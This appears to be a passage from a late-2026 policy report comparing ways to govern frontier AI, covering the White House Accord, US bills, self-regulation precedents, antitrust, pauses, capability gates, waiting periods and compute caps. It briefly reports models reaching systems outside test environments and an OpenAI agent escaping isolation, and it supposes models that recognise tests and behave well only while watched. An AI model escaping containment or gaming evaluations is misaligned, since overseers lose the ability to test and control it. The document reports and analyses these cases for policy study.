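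Frontier laws may not cover promises of this kind even when a company makes them. In December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's older, voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. If other companies also keep two documents, their fuller promises will be in the one they can change more freely, and California's fines will presumably apply only to the less comprehensive one.

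### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Under the two-page accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

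1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

No American frontier law currently requires an outside check on safety controls. The wording about break-ins responds to tests, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models reached systems outside the test environment.

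But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. It contained no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signers. They now have until the end of the year to form the internal team and hire the auditor, and January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company that misses a date faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

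The terms that Mascellino lists do not set an acceptable level of risk or require the auditors' findings to be published. In the previous section's language, the accord covers compliance but leaves adequacy to the signers.

The companies may take the accord more seriously than its wording suggests. The administration has kept frontier models off the market without publishing criteria, so a company that embarrassed it by missing a deadline could reasonably worry about its next release. That is a real incentive, but the public cannot inspect it and it might not survive a change of president. The Federal Trade Commission could also pursue a company that deceived its customers about its safety practices. Karpf cites the commission's former chair, Lina Khan, who thinks it could use its powers much more aggressively.

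The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals to do something similar, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** still has no binding federal safety standard, and only Democrats have formally signed on so far.
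- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which is a ceiling in Mingdong He's sense.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would make models meet government standards and put government evaluators inside the companies.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties.

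Supporters of binding rules might welcome the accord because it could cover the period before such rules take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, and at the recent pace of releases, several generations of models would come out before then. Even if companies only partly kept their promises, the accord would be better than nothing during those 18 months. But it would do harm if Congress treated it as a reason not to pass the law.

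### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

The American chemical industry tried a similar approach after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In the programme's early years, the association did not send outside inspectors or punish members who ignored the codes.

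King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies. They used the quantities of toxic chemicals that each plant reported to the government, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for the plant's size and type of business. They found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were also more likely to join.

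A likely explanation is that membership gave a dirty company some of the clean companies' reputation without making it clean up. The same could happen with an AI accord that treats a company with strict controls and a company with token ones as equal signers. The study doesn't show that all self-regulation fails, because it covered emissions, not the risk of another Bhopal, and the association later added outside certification. King and Lenox could test the programme only because federal law made both members and non-members report their emissions. Nobody could run a similar study of AI companies today, because no law makes all of them report comparable measures of safety.

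The nuclear industry's experience is more encouraging. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the utilities that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant and shares its ratings with the companies' chief executives, so those with badly run plants face pressure from their peers. Each company has a strong reason to care about the others' safety, since another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

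Besides peer pressure, plant owners face pressure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a reactor down, and from the industry's insurer, which considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums. These pressures combined at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the institute had criticised for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute then wrote bluntly to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards.

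The White House Accord has copied parts of the nuclear system, such as outside checks and reports to the board. It has no equivalent of the insurer, and its regulator acts on unwritten criteria. The utilities also competed less than AI companies do, because most of them sold power in separate territories. A utility lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor safely, but an AI laboratory that shares a safety method may help a direct rival launch sooner.

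### When rivals agree to slow down

Suppose two laboratories agree to delay their next models by three months for more testing. American antitrust law lets either laboratory delay on its own but restricts agreements between competitors to hold back a product. Good intentions don't excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, rejecting the association's argument that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

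Felstead says cooperation could reduce AI risk, for example through an agreement to pause at set danger thresholds, joint testing, or sharing incident reports. Sharing incident reports is probably safer legally, and members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange some information. But companies now have less official guidance. Until 2024, federal antitrust agencies had guidelines that recognised the benefits of some cooperation between competitors. Anthropic asked that year for new guidance on which safety work was legal.

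The risk became concrete on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements alone seem weak evidence of an agreement, since executives can hold the same opinion without coordinating. But even a weak case might lead a cautious lawyer to advise a company to skip the next safety meeting, because a plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss. If a delay cost 10 million subscribers $20 each, the companies would owe $600 million if they lost.

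A broad antitrust exemption would create a different danger, because AI companies allowed to agree on safety standards could agree on low ones. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a joint research programme as cover for a conspiracy to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting the conspiracy.

A duty set by law avoids much of this problem. If a statute requires 100 hours of testing, each company can comply without agreeing on anything with its rivals. Companies can also lobby for such a law together, since American courts generally protect joint efforts to persuade the government. Felstead notes that the EU AI Act already improves safety practices "in a coordinated manner" through the duties it places on developers of the riskiest models.

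Companies have weaker protection from antitrust law when a law or an accord leaves them to write the standard. The White House Accord's signers have agreed to meet regularly to write theirs, and a president's signature doesn't suspend antitrust law. Discussing how to run a test is probably fine, but agreeing on how many months a model must wait before release is much riskier, so an official should set such numbers.

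## How does a floor compare with a pause, and what of rivals abroad?

A floor lets a developer that meets the minimum build a more powerful model, while a pause does not. A floor can also act as a pause if a legislature sets a minimum that nobody yet knows how to meet. Most pause proposals would bind only frontier developers, but one draft treaty would reach much smaller firms.

### Who has asked for a pause, and on what terms?

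In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the important developers, and for governments to impose it if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

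The October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for an open-ended ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would not affect a startup training a medical model. It would last until scientists broadly agree that they can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, published a more detailed plan in November 2025. Under its draft treaty, an agreement led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold for a frontier model. Governments would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The startup in the earlier example, which rented a hundred chips, would be using a monitored cluster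 and would reach the training limit after about four months at full speed. This is the only pause proposal here that comes close to covering literally "all developers".

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for the option to pause rather than for a pause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. The company thinks "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI designs and develops its own successor, could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. It wants the option so that "societal structures and alignment research" have time to catch up, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

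Anthropic's conditions for any slowdown were that it should be coordinated and verifiable, according to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that governments would take part along with the leading developers. Laboratories in several countries would agree in advance on what would start and end a pause, according to *What’s Happening Now*. One laboratory could stop immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mainly "change who the front-runner is".

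A month later, more than 1,000 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter with a milder request. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes the signatories as asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing", which means controlling how fast capabilities grow without necessarily stopping their growth.

### Why stop before there is a standard?

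A floor needs a standard, and nobody knows which standard would make a superhuman system safe. The 100 hours of expert attack in the earlier pathogen example may be a reasonable test when the experts are cleverer than the model, but a model cleverer than them could recognise the test and behave well until it was over. Testing such a model for 1,000 hours might reveal no more than testing it for 100.

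Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody can yet make a convincing case, even in theory, that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

Capabilities also keep growing while regulators write and revise the rules. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow more than twentyfold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. Regulators might then start enforcing a standard designed for much weaker models.

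In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

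Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, and says Amodei at first seemed to want to slow to 50 but now seems to want 85. But a slower driver has more time to brake once the edge comes into view, so the comparison favours stopping only if developers would get no usable warning before a catastrophe. Westover thinks they have already had warnings, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and that stopping may take them longer than they expect.

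### What would a pause cost?

Slowing AI development would delay its benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that has since become curable, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years.

Suppose that AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly ten million cancer deaths in the world each year. Delaying that by a year would result in a million more deaths. But if a year's pause reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 8,000, it would prevent more deaths on average than it caused. That is a small reduction, so people who take the risk of extinction seriously usually find the lost benefits a weak objection to a pause. The objection is much stronger if the pause wouldn't reduce the danger at all, for example because somebody else carried on developing AI.

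A pause therefore depends on verification, which is harder for a partial pause than a total one. An inspector can easily tell that a data centre has no power, but if the centre may keep serving customers and only has to stop training, the inspector must find out what its chips are computing. Scientific American treats AI's reliance on massive computing infrastructure as a complication for monitoring, although that infrastructure is also hard to hide.

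Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction short of switching off the chips needs regular, audited reports on how companies use their computing power. Otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Hidden chips are also a problem for a floor, since a developer could use them to train an untested model. But the developer would have less reason to hide chips than under a pause, because a floor would let it train the model openly once it had done the tests.

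Computing power can also build up during a pause. Suppose a developer doubles its stock of chips every year, and a two-year pause stops training but not chip production. Its first training run after the pause could use four times as much computing power as its last one before it. Researchers would have had no chance to study an intermediate model trained with twice as much, and two years of improvements in algorithms could make the jump even larger.

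Governments could limit this by restricting chip production, or by raising the permitted training compute in steps when the pause ended. They would have to enforce those limits just when every developer wanted to catch up. MIRI's draft is meant to avoid the problem by restricting some AI research as well as monitoring the chips.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position, and prefers adjusting the speed. But Leicht says nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it. Two mechanisms have since become fairly specific.

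### Gates that stop a model until its safeguards match

A capability gate blocks a developer from training or releasing a model above a stated level of capability until its safety and security have improved to match. Amodei proposed such gates in November in his principles for a federal law. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

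Suppose the gate is the point at which a model can help a novice make a pathogen. A developer whose model reached it during training would have to stop until the safeguards had withstood 100 hours of expert attack and foreign spies couldn't easily steal the weights. A competitor that had already met both conditions could continue. A gate therefore pauses companies individually, and each can end its pause by its own efforts. It also applies before anyone has shown an imminent danger, unlike the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act.

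Anthropic has set itself a gate of this kind. Parekh reports that the company has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. The company could reverse this decision, as it could its other voluntary steps.

Westover has several objections to using gates as the main way to pace AI:

- **Theft.** A developer may discover a method that makes models much more capable. If its security is poor, someone can steal the method before any model reaches the gate.
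- **Lateness.** A promise to stop later is hard for rivals to believe, and it leaves little time to negotiate with China once the danger is close.
- **Avoidance.** A developer has less reason to run tests in which its model might do something alarming, such as hacking tests.
- **Uneven treatment.** Without a clear method for judging a safety case, officials can favour one company over another.

Westover adds that a gate might block models for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. This error and the approval of a dangerous model would both result from the same weakness in the tests, so it is hard to say which is more likely. Lifland would still give the government the power to block models, arguing that it would judge better than companies weighing the public's risks against their own benefits.

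### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

A waiting period doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. Under Amodei's proposal, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". A qualified agency could then lengthen the wait substantially. The wait is meant to stop a loop in which each new model is immediately used to build the next, before anyone understands what has changed.

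Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work and customers may be able to use it too. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

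The wait delays a developer by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the old model. If the new model would double the speed of research, 14 days of work with the old one achieves as much as 7 days with the new one, so the developer loses 7 days. A 90-day wait would set it back 45 days. If the new model speeds up research by only 10%, the two waits set the developer back about 1 day and 8 days. A waiting period therefore slows a developer most when its models contribute most to building their successors, which is when the danger of a runaway loop is greatest.

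Lifland's forecasts give a rough idea of the effect.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait rests on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. By the same method, the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful practice, but Häggström finds it hopelessly short. If six more generations of Claude followed the start of self-improvement, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total at most 84 days.

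In June, Jeremy Howard suggested a different rule, under which the laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research but would let everyone else use it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard, who doesn't want to slow AI down, said this would stop the frontier from advancing and keep one company from pulling too far ahead. However, a close rival could use the model to overtake its maker, so the frontier would probably still advance.

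A limit on computing power would slow research more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capability research, 19% on customers and 4% on other research, including safety. After a shift, capability research might get 19%, customers 51% and other research 11%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the period of very rapid self-improvement by about a year, which they think is still too short to prevent an AI takeover. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a rough comparison, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

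Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines where extra computing power for safety should come from if a regulator limits both the delay and the loss to customers. In the model, taking it from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. So if the public will accept only a short delay, a duty to devote more computing power to safety may achieve nearly as much as slowing capability research. In Gan's earlier model of three laboratories, the risk was far lower, but only with a much longer delay.

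### A limit on how clever AI becomes

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter proposal. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They aren't calling for a stop now, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they describe continuing to build smarter AI as "imperative".

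The two essays propose different limits. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, sees Amodei as more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how far it gets ahead of people. A company that waited 90 days after every model could still eventually reach any level of intelligence, while one that obeyed only OpenAI's limit could advance as fast as it liked until it reached that limit. Altman and Brockman also worry that people might be unable to control even a well-aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

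OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing among four equally likely options. The test costs little to run, and its results are hard to dispute if everyone uses the same secret text. But it doesn't show whether a model can make a pathogen. Reinforcement learning after the main training run can also add abilities without improving perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build something dangerous.

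Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin points out that they don't say where it should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Without these details, the proposal is closer to a voluntary commitment than a floor. OpenAI does say that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models when one of its agents got out of an isolated environment in September. Amodei's proposal is more developed, because he wants a law and gives a number of days. He also wants it to be a floor in the preemption sense, with states free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) approves of this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

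### Would developers abroad gain?

The most common political objection to all of these limits is that China will overtake a country that adopts them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that a country gives up safety rules in the hope of winning the race. Each country then cites the others' lack of rules as a reason to have none, and all of them end up less safe. The governments are in the same position as the companies in the two-developer example.

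Abiri argues that the sacrifice depends on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead gained by deregulating will last, but the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is that rules slow innovation, but clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that moving faster makes a country more secure, but racing also spreads the means to make biological weapons and encourages developers to release systems they can't control.

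The argument about leads is roughly right, though a gap in test scores doesn't show how many months one country is behind. Parekh reports Amodei's more recent view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. But a short lead is also easy to lose, as the objectors fear. The argument about innovation is weaker, because Europe's privacy law was followed by less investment in young technology firms, although a rule for a few frontier developers needn't have that effect.

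A floor can reduce a country's lead over its rivals less than a pause would. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese developers. If a floor requires a month of testing before each release, and the Americans train their next model during that month, their lead falls to eight months and stays there. If they instead pause for a year while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the Americans end up three months behind.

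But Chinese developers might also slow down. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese developers learn from American models by distillation and could steal American algorithms, so they would have less to copy if the American frontier slowed. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from such copying, but if it were half, China would advance by only six months during the year-long pause, and the United States would still lead by three months.

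A floor can also protect a country's lead. Westover warns that American laboratories have such poor security that foreign governments could steal their methods. If a spy steals the weights of the fastest developer's model, the country no longer has a lead in that model. A security rule that delays development by a few weeks may therefore be worthwhile even to somebody who cares only about beating China.

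Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would slow frontier AI development in America and tighten controls on exports to China, and Mowshowitz lists three bills that he supports for this purpose. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei over China and open-source AI all year. Export controls might preserve America's lead during a slowdown, but they could also make China less willing to agree to one.

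### Market access and models anyone can download

A government can apply its floor to foreign developers by making it a condition of selling in its market. American car safety standards work this way, since a Japanese car needs the same certification as one from Detroit. The EU AI Act and the American state frontier laws do too. A domestic developer therefore loses no customers at home to a foreign rival with lower standards, provided the rival's model is above the threshold.

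This works as long as the market is worth the cost of complying. A foreign company that expects $50 million in sales will pay $5 million to comply, but one that expects $2 million will stay out of the market. In a third country without such a law, an American developer would still have compliance costs that a Chinese one didn't. Audits and staff would cost a very large developer only a small fraction of its revenue, so that disadvantage should be minor, though a long wait before release would matter more.

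Downloadable models are the main gap. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights for free has no sales to lose, and removing the model from one website doesn't remove the copies. Congress could bar American cloud companies and model-sharing sites from offering models that hadn't met the standard. That would keep such a model out of most hospitals and banks, but not off a criminal's own computers. It would also deprive startups of a cheap model to build on. An American pause would have the same gap, and only an agreement that included China could prevent the release of new models of this kind.

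A floor for American developers can therefore delay a danger without permanently removing it. If a downloadable model matches a restricted American one nine months later, defenders have nine months to prepare. That time can be valuable for securing software. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important systems, which their owners could start to fix. Nine months would help much less against a new pathogen, because people are harder to protect than software.

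### What have governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to a common standard or a pause. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump said afterwards the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but didn't say which ones. According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control".

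Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. An incident channel is modest, but it could show each government which failures the other has seen, and it doesn't require inspectors in anyone's data centres.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Most of these would also be part of a floor. Burnham has suggested that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain may ask other countries for rules that it hasn't yet adopted.

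The Basle agreement set a common minimum for bank capital, which each country wrote into its own rules and enforced on its own banks. A shared AI floor could become binding in the same way, with each government inspecting its own developers. A shared pause would need more trust because one secret project could give a country a decisive advantage, so each side would want to inspect the other's chips.

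### Which facts would favour which approach?

| Approach | What it requires | What it prevents | What it leaves exposed | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor without a gate | Tests, safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Rivals gaining by skipping basic safety work | Dangers that tests miss, and capabilities that outgrow the rules | Small failures give warning before large ones |
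| Capability gate | Matching safeguards before training or release above a threshold | Use of models whose known dangers exceed their safeguards | Stolen methods, and mistaken or biased approvals | Auditors learn to judge whether a powerful model is safe |
| Waiting period | 60–90 days before a new model helps build its successor | The fastest form of self-improvement | Misuse of the new model, and progress made with older ones | New models account for most of the speed-up in research |
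| Cap on research computing | Audited reports and a limit such as 15% | Very rapid growth in capabilities | Hidden chips, and a jump when the cap ends | Auditors can tell what chips are doing |
| Pause in one country | A halt to frontier training | New dangerous models from that country | Foreign developers, and downloadable models | Rivals depend heavily on copying that country's models |
| Pause by treaty | Agreement between the US and China, with inspections | New frontier models in every country that complies | Secret projects, lost benefits, and a jump afterwards | Safety research needs many years, and inspections work |

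Some of this evidence could arrive soon. If Anthropic's staff find serious faults in a new model during its 14-day wait, that would support requiring a longer wait by law. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because two weeks may be too short to find them. A successful audit of one company's computing power would make both a cap and a treaty more practical.

The time that safety research needs matters most, but it is much harder to observe. If developers need only a few extra months to learn to control superintelligence, the United States could use gates and waiting periods to give them that time within its present lead. If they need ten years, no country could wait that long alone, and only a treaty, of these approaches, could provide the time.
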